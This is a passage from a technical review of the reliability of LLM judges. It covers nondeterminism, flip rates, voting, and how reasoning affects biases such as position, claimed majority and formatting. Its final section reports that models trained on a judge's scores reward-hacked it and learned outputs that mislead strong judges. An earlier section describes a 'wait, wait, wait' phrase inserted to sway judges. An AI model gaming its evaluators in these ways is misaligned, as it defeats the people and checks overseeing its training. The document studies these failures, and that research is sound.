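In the first line, the sum of the two small numbers is just large enough to round the result up. In the second, each is added separately and is too small to change the 1.

Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server batches together. Different splits usually change a token's probability only slightly, but that can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The two outputs diverged from that word on.

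Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, compared with 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason before answering. The reasoning model's output length typically varied by about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for the other model. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on this test disappeared for both. On MATH500, where 500 problems average out individual changes, the two models' accuracy varied by similar amounts (1.04 and 0.83 points).

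Longer outputs have more chances to diverge. If each token has a small probability q of coming out differently, the chance of at least one difference in n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that two identical runs have a one in 10,000 chance of diverging at each token. They would then diverge 2% of the time over a 200-token explanation and 63% of the time over 10,000 tokens of thinking. Runs that diverge may still reach the same verdict.

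Changing the batch size does not always change a model's outputs. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that a small local model produced identical outputs at batch sizes from 1 to 32, as long as the number format stayed the same. Switching between two 16-bit formats left only 41% of outputs identical. Someone who runs an open judge on their own machine may therefore get perfectly repeatable verdicts if they keep the number format fixed.

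Customers of a hosted model have less control, because the provider chooses the hardware and the batches. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can depend on the other requests in the batch. The provider may also send two identical requests to servers with different hardware. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari lists these as likely causes of changing verdicts but could not test them, because customers can't see how a provider handles their requests.

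Some reasoning modes, including Claude's, don't allow temperature 0. When Nghiem and colleagues turned on thinking for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a follow-up test, the temperature also rose from 0 to 1. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, reports that always-thinking models could not produce valid outputs with greedy decoding, so it ran thinking mode at temperature 0.6.

### Ten repeats at temperature 0

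Ayyagari measured how often four hosted judges changed their verdicts on identical requests. Each judge assessed answers from ten models on three benchmarks ten times at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compared each model's answer with a fixed reference answer from an older GPT-4 model. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10.

The first two columns of figures give the flip rate. The MT-Bench column shows how often two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher on a first-turn question, or about whether the models tied.

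| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Thinking setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 128-token budget |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | not reported |

To save time and money, Ayyagari gave Gemini the smallest thinking budget it accepts, 128 tokens, in both the pilots and the full study. The Claude judges presumably ran without thinking, since Claude's thinking mode does not allow temperature 0. The table shows how stable these judges are with little or no hidden reasoning.

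An average flip rate of 5% does not mean that every verdict has a 5% chance of changing. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the 12.5% where it ever wavered, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, and multiplying the two shares gives the overall rate:

0.125 × 0.396 ≈ 0.0495

The four judges differed mainly in how many wavering items they had. On those items, the share of pairs of runs that disagreed was similar for all four, at 34% to 40%, partly because it must be between 20% and 56% for any wavering item with two possible outcomes. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If nine runs favor one response and one favors the other, 9 pairs disagree, or 20%. If the runs split evenly, 25 pairs disagree, or 56%.

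Even one judge's flip rate can change a lot with the test setup. In a pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped about 2.9% of verdicts, over 20 times its rate in the full study. The pilot compared two Gemini models with each other and read verdicts from free text, while the full study compared each model with the reference and required verdicts in a fixed format. Either change could explain the difference.

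The true rates may also be higher than those in the table. Providers sometimes store a reply and reuse it for an identical request, and Ayyagari did not prevent this. If it happened more often for Haiku than for the other judges, it would explain some of Haiku's apparent stability.

### Why the overall ranking barely moved

Gemini's changing verdicts had little effect on its ranking of the ten models. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, its top model and the members of its top three and top five were the same in all ten runs. No model switched between beating the reference overall and losing to it.

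A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the judge prefers a model's answer to the reference with probability p on a given prompt. Two runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), which is half as much. A flip rate of 4.94% therefore implies an average variance of about 0.025, so the standard deviation of a win rate over 500 prompts is

√(0.025 / 500) ≈ 0.007

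or 0.7 percentage points between runs. Choosing a different set of 500 prompts would typically move the win rate by about 2 points, so the choice of prompts matters more than the judge's instability. Ayyagari's own analysis agrees. On Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighboring models were too close to separate statistically, and removing the judge's run-to-run variation from the calculation still left six.

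Small instabilities can still change rankings where models are nearly tied. Gemini reversed the order of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B on AlpacaEval 2 in four of ten runs. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but its top five on Arena-Hard differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. *MÖVE* (2026), which presents a German public-sector benchmark, repeated GPT-4o mini's scores ten times and found that the uncertainty in the averages was about as large as the typical gap between neighboring models. It recommends reading the rankings as broad tiers.

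Running one judge repeatedly also does not show whether another judge would agree. Ayyagari tested 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

### Fifty repeats at an ordinary temperature

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small non-reasoning OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared the same two responses 50 times at temperature 1. The responses were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately.

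Yagubyan reports an average flip rate of 13.6%, defined as the share of runs that differed from the judge's most common verdict. Ayyagari's flip rate is the chance that two random runs disagree. If a judge picks one response in 40 runs and the other in 10, the flip rate is 20% by Yagubyan's definition and about 32% by Ayyagari's. Yagubyan's average of 13.6% corresponds to between 14% and 24% by Ayyagari's definition. The order of the two responses also varied at random between Yagubyan's runs, so some of the flips may come from the change in order.

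The instability was concentrated in about half the questions. On 14 of the 29 questions, the minority verdict averaged 2.9% of runs, while on the other 15 it averaged 23.6%. Most of the unstable questions involved coding, writing or reasoning.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the minority share from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The true reduction is probably a little smaller, because Yagubyan ran only ten trials per question at temperature 0, and fewer trials tend to lower the measured minority share. For a judge truly split 50/50, the measured share would average about 44% over 50 trials but only 38% over ten.

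Rewording the prompt changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating a single prompt many times would not have exposed this.

### Repeatable scores that are consistently too low

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a pre-registered study, measured how strictly judges score and how much their scores vary between identical runs. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay at least three times at temperature 0.7.

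Eleven of the twelve judges scored lower on average than the human reference. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above it, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. But all twelve correlated with the human scores about equally well, at 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant difference in scores does not affect correlation.

Sunkavalli also divided the variation in scores by source:

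| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 56.7% |
| Some judges being stricter overall | 16.7% |
| Judges differing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same judge scoring the same essay again | 7.8% |
| Differences between writing prompts | 3.5% |
| Judges differing in strictness from prompt to prompt | 1.0% |

Verdicts therefore varied much more between judges than between runs of the same judge. Setting the sampling temperature to 0 removed 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, but changed each judge's average by no more than 9 points.

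Averaging more runs can do little to reduce a judge's error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's root-mean-square error was 243 points after averaging three runs. If its scores vary from run to run as much as the average judge's, averaging infinitely many runs would lower the error only to about 242. Subtracting the constant 189-point offset from its scores would lower the error to about 153. A developer can estimate the offset from essays that humans have scored. Correcting scores with an offset estimated from 100 such essays reduced the judges' average error from 191 to 160 points.

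The human scores are an imperfect reference, because each essay has only one, from a practice website. But the judges were also too strict on 1,400 English essays that two trained people had scored. The two people differed in strictness by about 1% of the scale, while the eleven LLM judges tested gave scores that averaged 12% to 31% lower than theirs.

These judges had only 100 tokens for each reply, so the study does not show whether long reasoning would correct their strictness. Judges can also be stable but biased in pairwise judging. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) identified two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B, that had repeat reliability above 0.95 but clearly favored responses in one position.

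### What majority voting recovers

Running a judge several times and taking the most common verdict removes some of the random variation. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict on an item with probability p = 0.7. Two runs disagree when one gives the usual verdict and the other does not:

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

For an odd number of runs n, the chance that the majority matches the usual verdict is

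Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For five runs, the three terms cover three, four or five usual verdicts:

0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | Two runs disagree | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49.5% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 70% | 42% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
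| 90% | 18% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Voting needs few runs when the judge has a clear preference and many when it is nearly undecided. Yagubyan found the same pattern in real verdicts. A single run matched the judge's most common verdict over 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Raising that to 90% took a vote over about three runs, and 95% took eleven. On the 15 unstable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%.

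These percentages measure agreement with the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan calls the minority verdicts "incorrect", but the study had no trusted labels, so some of them may have been right. If the usual verdict is wrong and appears in 70% of runs, a single run is right 30% of the time and a majority vote of 11 runs is right only 8%.

Voting can still improve average accuracy if the judge's usual verdict is right on most items. Suppose it is right on 80% of them, and the judge gives its usual verdict 70% of the time on every item. One run is then right on

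0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of items. A majority of 5 is right on 70% and a majority of 11 on 75%. More runs bring accuracy closer to 80% but never past it. A different rule for combining the runs, such as the unanimous rule in Grayzel's proof grading, can do better when most errors go in one direction.

### Spending repeats where scores vary

Scoring every item the same number of times wastes calls if the judge scores most items consistently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton developed a method that gives more repeats to items whose scores vary more. It estimates each item's variance from the scores collected so far, then uses the next calls on the items with the greatest uncertainty. The goal is to minimize the largest error in any item's average score.

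Apart from a factor that grows slowly, they prove that this largest error is at most about

√(Σσᵢ² / B)

where σᵢ² is the variance of item i's score and B is the total number of calls.

For example, suppose you can call a judge 1,000 times to score 100 responses. The repeated scores have a standard deviation of 2 points for each of ten responses and 0.5 for each of the other 90. The variances add up to 10 × 4 + 90 × 0.25 = 62.5.

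| Allocation | Runs per unstable item | Runs per stable item | Standard error, unstable items | Standard error, stable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| In proportion to variance | 64 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Equal allocation would need 6,400 calls to reduce the largest standard error to 0.25. In practice, the variances are unknown at the start, so the method has to use some calls to estimate them. Saha and colleagues report that its worst-case error on HelpSteer2, a set of prompts and responses, is significantly smaller than with equal allocation.

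Yagubyan recommends a simpler version for pairwise verdicts, with 5 to 10 runs on every item and 20 to 50 on those that look close. Starting with fewer runs is risky. An item with a 70/30 split gives three identical verdicts 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), so it would often look settled after three runs. Variance-based allocation also cannot find stable errors, because an item that the judge gets wrong every time has no variance and receives the fewest repeats.

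### Whether more reasoning raises or lowers the flip rate

Nobody appears to have published a judge's flip rate at several effort levels, and more reasoning could plausibly change it in either direction. If a judge splits 60/40 between two verdicts, two runs disagree 48% of the time. A calculation that exposes an error could lead the judge to the same verdict 95% of the time, which would reduce disagreement to 9.5%. On a question of taste, longer thinking might just give the judge more considerations to weigh differently each time.

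Ayyagari thought a larger budget could make Gemini 2.5 Pro either more or less stable, and suggested testing which with ten runs on 50 prompts. That may be too few to detect anything but a large change, because in the first pilot, which was the same size, the entire 6.4% flip rate came from ten items whose verdicts changed between runs.

Del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) measured Gemini's stability at its default thinking setting on a very different task. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, they had it score 20 plans for an asteroid-mining mission five times each against 26 yes/no criteria. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the plans, was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the average of five. A correlation between scores cannot be compared with a flip rate on pairs, so these results do not show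 whether the default setting was steadier than the 128-token budget.

The closest controlled evidence comes from comparing judges with and without written reasoning. In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) ran two open models ten times per item, using one prompt for a direct verdict and another for reasoning first. They tested pairwise judging, pointwise scoring and judging with a reference answer on two datasets. The judge was less consistent when it wrote out its reasoning in all 36 comparisons in their main results, which cover three temperatures.

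For one of the models, Qwen3-Next-80B, some of this may be a formatting problem. On one dataset, its pairwise replies with reasoning were unreadable about a quarter of the time. The other model, Gemma 3 27B, had almost no unreadable replies at the two lower temperatures and still became less stable:

| Gemma 3 27B, average flip rate | Direct verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.01 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
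| Temperature 1 | 6.5% | 12.2% |

The extra variation did not generally come with better verdicts. In pairwise judging at temperature 1, Gemma's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench fell from 59% to 56% when it reasoned first. But neither model had been trained to reason at length before answering, and a short prompted explanation may affect stability differently from thousands of thinking tokens.

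By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent after it removed the explanation from their prompts, although some of the strongest held steady or improved on its harder test. Its measures included whether a judge's scores agreed with its own pairwise choices, which is different from whether the judge repeats a verdict. Reasoning could make a judge's verdicts more consistent with each other while also making each one vary more between runs.

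Comparisons between different models also leave it unclear whether reasoning makes verdicts more consistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than Llama 3.1 over three runs on MT-Bench, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.507 compared with 0.265. But the models differ in much more than reasoning, and Llama was more consistent when rating the fluency of summaries.

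Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, combined repeated runs with a change in reasoning settings, although their models chose between values instead of judging answers. Each model answered each of 18 dilemmas 40 times, with the labels A and B swapped in half the runs. They scored how one-sided the choices were, from 0 for an even split to 1 for the same option every time. Turning on adaptive thinking at maximum effort lowered this score from 0.79 to 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.66 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.8.

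Reasoning also made both models less likely to stick to one letter regardless of which option it stood for. That alone should have made their choices more one-sided, because sticking to a letter splits the choices evenly between the options when the labels swap. The lower figures therefore suggest that reasoning made the choices vary more between runs, but the two effects can't be separated using the averages. A decisive check is also least likely to help with dilemmas that have no right answer.

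### Separating the effect of effort from noise

A switch rate between two effort levels includes the judge's ordinary instability. For verdicts with two possible outcomes, a short calculation separates them. Let p be the probability of choosing response A at low effort and q the probability at high effort. One run at each level gives different verdicts with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The flip rates are 2p(1 − p) at low effort and 2q(1 − q) at high effort. Rearranging the terms gives

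switch rate = average of the two flip rates + (p − q)²

Only the last term reflects a change caused by effort. Averaged over many items, it is the mean squared change in the judge's probability of choosing A. If the flip rate is 5% at both levels and the switch rate is 6%, effort accounts for the remaining 1 percentage point. That could come from a complete reversal on one item in a hundred, or from a shift of 10 percentage points on every item.

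Each effort level also needs its own flip-rate measurement. Suppose the flip rate is 8% at low effort and 2% at high effort, and the switch rate is 6%. Subtracting only the low-effort flip rate from the switch rate would give −2%, which is impossible because a squared change can't be negative. Subtracting the average of the two flip rates, 5%, again leaves 1%.

Ten of Grayzel's 200 verdicts changed, a switch rate of 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about the same share of its Arena-Hard verdicts between runs with identical settings. That rate can't serve as a baseline for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the model and task are different, but it shows that noise alone can produce a switch rate of about 5%. Noise could also account for the 13.5% switch rate that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found on ambiguous answers, since those are the items on which a judge's verdict is most likely to change between identical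 runs.

*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) compared OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort on 100 coding tasks and found its reasoning very similar across the levels. To tell whether the remaining differences came from effort, a researcher would need to know how similar two runs at the same level are.

Two runs at each level are enough to estimate both flip rates and the switch rate, but the estimates are rough on a small test. With 200 items, a measured flip rate of 5% has a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%.

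## How reasoning changes a judge's biases

Reasoning often makes a judge harder to sway with irrelevant details, mainly on questions where the judge can work out the right answer. It does not remove the judge's biases, and there is little evidence that raising the effort level reduces them further. A reasoning judge that does well on a fixed test can also fail when a developer uses it to train another model.

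### How a bias test works

A bias test changes something that should not affect the verdict and has the judge decide again. The experimenter might swap the two responses, pad one with filler, add a made-up citation, or insert a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer one of them. The judge's consistency under that change is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Many researchers draw on CALM, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues that covers twelve such biases.

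Some verdicts would have changed in a plain rerun, so the experimenter has to subtract that noise. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and calculated

excess = C − R

where C is the share of verdicts that survive a plain repeat and R is the share that survive the change. Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated 90.7% of its verdicts on a set of varied user questions. If 88% of them survived a claimed majority, the claim would account for only 2.7 points. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2%, so the same 88% would mean an effect of 10.2 points.

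The result also depends on which response contains the cue. A judge that penalizes citations looks more accurate when the citation is on the worse response and less accurate when it is on the better one. Lukassen and colleagues found this in eight models that return only a probability for each response. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% with an invented citation on the worse response, and fell to 41% with one on the better response. A test that put citations only on the worse response would have missed this drop in accuracy.

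### The same judge with thinking on and off

The most direct evidence comes from Jayarao and colleagues, who ran CALM-style tests on Qwen3-4B with thinking on and off. They drew 1,000 samples from RewardBench. For the length test, they used only items with checkable answers and had another model lengthen the wrong response. The table gives consistency in percent, without thinking and then with it.

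| What changed | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the responses | 95.25 → 95.25 | 72.81 → 80.04 | 88.92 → 93.38 | 76.44 → 96.40 | 83.36 → 91.27 |
| Claimed majority | 92.16 → 93.43 | 79.24 → 84.42 | 90.34 → 93.74 | 84.45 → 95.50 | 86.55 → 91.77 |
| Claimed author | 97.74 → 96.94 | 85.68 → 83.69 | 94.85 → 95.71 | 86.52 → 96.62 | 91.20 → 93.24 |
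| Demographic label | 95.54 → 95.41 | 79.27 → 87.87 | 92.34 → 93.88 | 84.04 → 95.60 | 87.80 → 93.19 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 94.70 → 95.37 | 84.10 → 89.07 | 93.55 → 94.00 | 84.42 → 96.60 | 89.19 → 93.76 |
| Length of the wrong response | not tested | 59.45 → 71.89 | not tested | 88.28 → 95.06 | 73.86 → 83.48 |

Average consistency rose for every cue, but most of the gain came from the mathematics and code in the Reasoning section. In that section, consistency rose 13 points across the first five cues, compared with about 5 in Chat Hard, 2 in Safety and almost nothing in Chat.

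Thinking improved consistency least for the claimed-author cue, a sentence attributing a response to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert. Consistency fell by 0.8 points in Chat and 2.0 in Chat Hard. Those drops are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that thinking helped with this cue outside the Reasoning section.

### How much of the gain follows from accuracy

Thinking also made this judge much more accurate, and an accurate judge has little room to be inconsistent. Whenever the verdict changes with the order of the responses, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If a is the accuracy averaged over both orders, then

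position consistency ≥ 2a − 1

With thinking, the judge was 96.08% accurate in the Reasoning section, so its position consistency there had to be at least 92.16%. That accounts for nearly 16 of the 20 points it gained. (This assumes that accuracy was about the same on the pairs in the bias test as on the whole section.)

The arithmetic does not settle what caused what, because becoming less sensitive to order also raises accuracy. It helps to separate the pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders from those where its verdict depended on the order. The published accuracy and consistency figures imply these shares, in percent:

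| Section | Wrong in both orders | Verdict depended on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.5 → 1.5 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Chat Hard | 26.3 → 11.2 | 27.2 → 20.0 |
| Safety | 10.3 → 9.0 | 11.1 → 6.6 |
| Reasoning | 11.2 → 2.1 | 23.6 → 3.6 |

In the Reasoning section, stable errors and order-dependent verdicts both fell by more than 80%. Getting better at finding the correct answer would be enough to produce this pattern, even if the judge had not become more resistant to position bias. In Chat Hard, stable errors fell by more than half, but order-dependent verdicts fell by only about a quarter. Safety is the only section where order-dependent verdicts fell much more than stable errors (40% compared with 12%), so it is the best evidence that thinking reduced position bias itself.

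Even that evidence is limited, because Jayarao and colleagues ran the judge at temperature 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, and did not subtract run-to-run noise. Some of the order-dependent verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same, and the share may differ with and without thinking.

### Larger reasoning judges in 2025

An earlier study of larger models, *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output, with their closest non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and with GPT-4o. All five are now well behind the frontier. The models chose between responses from four preference datasets and answered ten-option questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology.

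Judges were much less accurate when they were falsely told that most people preferred the wrong response. The table shows the published results averaged over the four preference datasets.

| Judge | Accuracy before the claim | Accuracy after the claim | Verdicts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 70% | 50% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 39% | 67% |
| R1-trained Llama 70B (reasoning) | 68% | 40% | 67% |
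| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 37% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 66% | 90% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, reasoning models kept more of their verdicts than related models in seven of eight comparisons, although the paper concludes that reasoning models were no more robust than the others. Reasoning did not make the judges safe, since R1 still lost 20 points. The most robust judge, GPT-4o, was not a reasoning model, so other differences between models can matter more.

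The results for position are similar. R1 was on average 11 points more accurate when the correct response came last, which Wang and colleagues link to training on text in which the answer follows the reasoning. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a larger gap of about 35 points, so the preference isn't limited to reasoning models.

To test their explanation, they inserted a phrase that imitates reflection, "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it", between the two responses. They report that this pushed the DeepSeek models, including DeepSeek-V3, further toward the second response, and they call the effect superficial reflection bias. They published this result only as a plot. A control with an ordinary sentence in the same place would help to show whether the reflective wording mattered or any interruption would have had the same effect.

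The effect of fake expert support for a wrong answer depended on the subject. In mathematics and chemistry, R1 lost an average of 8 points of accuracy and V3 lost 29. In history and psychology, each lost about 15. This resembles the accuracy results for the Qwen3 judges, where thinking helped with calculations much more than with knowledge. The R1-trained Llama fits this pattern less well, because it lost more accuracy than Llama 3.3 in every subject except chemistry. These questions also required the model to pick an answer from a list, which is closer to solving a problem than to judging someone else's response.

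### Biases in newer judges

Position bias has nearly disappeared from some newer judges. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested five current models: Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the Haiku and Sonnet versions of Claude 5.5. Swapping the order of the responses changed at most 6 in 100 of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In none of the five did a claimed majority have an effect clearly above 5 in 100, the threshold for counting it as a bias. Lukassen and colleagues did not test the "wait" phrase, so it is unclear whether current judges still react to it.

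Padding in the better response still made all five newer judges less likely to choose it, and emotional language and invented citations also affected them. On the mathematics and science items, where the cues were padding and emotional tone, their accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of this drop may reflect sound judgment, because both responses in those pairs reach the correct answer and the better one is better mainly because it is clearer. Padding or an angry tone could remove that advantage.

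In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found a similar split in five slightly older judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. An answer's position had almost no effect on their choices, but its formatting did affect them. Shown the same content in plain prose and in markdown with features such as headings and lists, four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time.

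The position result may be too optimistic, because Soumik measured it with two identical responses and allowed ties. A judge can easily call a tie when the responses are identical and still favor one position when they differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five judges, clearly favored one position in the tests by Norman, Rivera and Hughes.

Nobody has shown that reasoning caused the decline in position bias. The newer models differ from the old ones in many ways, and Lukassen and colleagues did not vary reasoning effort. Two of their five judges required hidden reasoning and ran at low effort.

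The closest comparison is between Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote a short explanation before its verdict, and two models built on it that return only probabilities. A claim of majority support changed 6 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 and 27 in 100 for the other two. The difference could come from the missing explanation, the extra training that turned Qwen into those models, or the different format of the request.

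### Whether more effort reduces bias

Only one of these studies both varied a judge's effort level and measured bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score a single response with a rubric. The order in which the rubric lists the possible scores can influence the score a judge gives, even though there is no second response to swap.

If a list of five scores is rotated so that each score appears equally often in each place, an unbiased judge would pick each place 20% of the time. On a set of human-written stories scored this way, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first place 26.4% of the time in the main test, while Gemma 3 27B picked the last 29.3% of the time. Using rotated lists instead of a fixed list changed which of four responses scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset.

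Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort reduced this bias but did not remove it. Xu and colleagues measured the bias with chi-squared, which is larger when the choices are further from even and is statistically significant above 9.49. It fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. They describe the relationship as non-monotone, but by a rough calculation the drop is about four standard errors and the rise is less than one. The safer reading is that bias fell from low to medium effort and then leveled off.

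Other changes to the prompt can weaken the preference more than asking for more reasoning does. Across several judges, adding worked reference points for the two ends of the scale reduced the estimated strength of the preference by 34%, while asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced it by 1%.

Evidence from tasks other than judging also gives little reason to expect much from extra effort:

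- Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave models 30 business decisions containing irrelevant features, such as an arbitrary number or a different framing. No model's bias fell reliably as it used more thinking tokens. The range was narrow, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of only 620 tokens under a cap of 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every cap above zero.
- Won and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on their dilemmas at each effort level. More effort made it think more often but had no clear effect on its choices or its tendency to stick to one position.
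- In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models chose between economic options with and without written reasoning. The estimated position bias grew in three of them, and in the fourth it changed direction and became stronger.

These tasks often have no correct answer to calculate, which is where reasoning helped the Qwen3 judge least.

### When a judge trains another model

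Using a judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning is a much harder test of the judge than a bias test is, because training repeatedly steers the model toward responses that the judge overrates.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) compared judges that reason with judges that don't. They treated one strong model, gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, as the standard of correct judgment, and used its 0 to 9 scores of responses to train smaller Qwen3 judges of both kinds. Each judge then provided the reward for training three other models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored those models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

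A fixed test of 738 examples measured how well the judges agreed with the standard before they were used to train other models. The table shows this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, and what happened to the models each judge trained.

| Judge | Agreement with the standard | The standard's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
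| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the standard | 89.72 | Similar failure |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the standard | 85.94 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the standard | 89.34 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning without the standard's examples | 85.10 | Similar failure |
| 8B, reasoning without the standard's examples | 85.99 | Similar failure |

Agreement with the standard on the fixed test did not predict which judges would work well for training. The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the standard more than the 4B reasoning judge did, and with rubrics it had the highest agreement in the table. But the models trained with it learned to get nearly perfect scores from it while their scores from the standard fell, a failure known as reward hacking. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

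Reasoning alone did not make a judge successful either. The successful judges had first learned to imitate the standard's written reasoning. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point on the fixed test, but the standard gave high ratings only to models trained with the judge that had access to that reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also varied effort by having 8B judges learn from the standard's reasoning at low, medium or high effort.

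| Effort of the reasoning examples | Average thinking tokens | Agreement with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Measured by the standard, the low-effort judge led to the most severe reward hacking, the medium-effort judge trained better models, and the high-effort judge trained the best ones. Each judge had learned from different examples, so this comparison differs from raising the effort setting on a finished judge. It does suggest that a judge with very short reasoning is easier to exploit.

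The trained models also learned to produce outputs that mislead strong LLM judges, including the standard itself, so the standard's high scores do not prove that the responses were good. A judge that imitates the standard's reasoning may also make the same errors. The model in training would then exploit those errors, and the standard could not detect that it was doing so.

Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore doesn't establish that a judge will be reliable under optimization. The test measures average performance on a given mix of responses, while training changes the mix. Suppose a judge greatly overrates one unusual kind of response that makes up 1 in 1,000 ordinary responses. A random test of 738 examples would contain none of them with probability

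0.999⁷³⁸ ≈ 0.48

A single response that the judge wrongly scores highly would barely affect its accuracy. But if a model being trained on the judge's scores produces such a response, the high reward makes it more likely to produce another, and eventually most of its responses could be like this. To catch the problem, a developer would need to keep checking the judge on fresh outputs from the model in training. People would need to do some of the checking, since a second LLM judge may make the same mistakes.

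## How judging accuracy changes as the input gets longer

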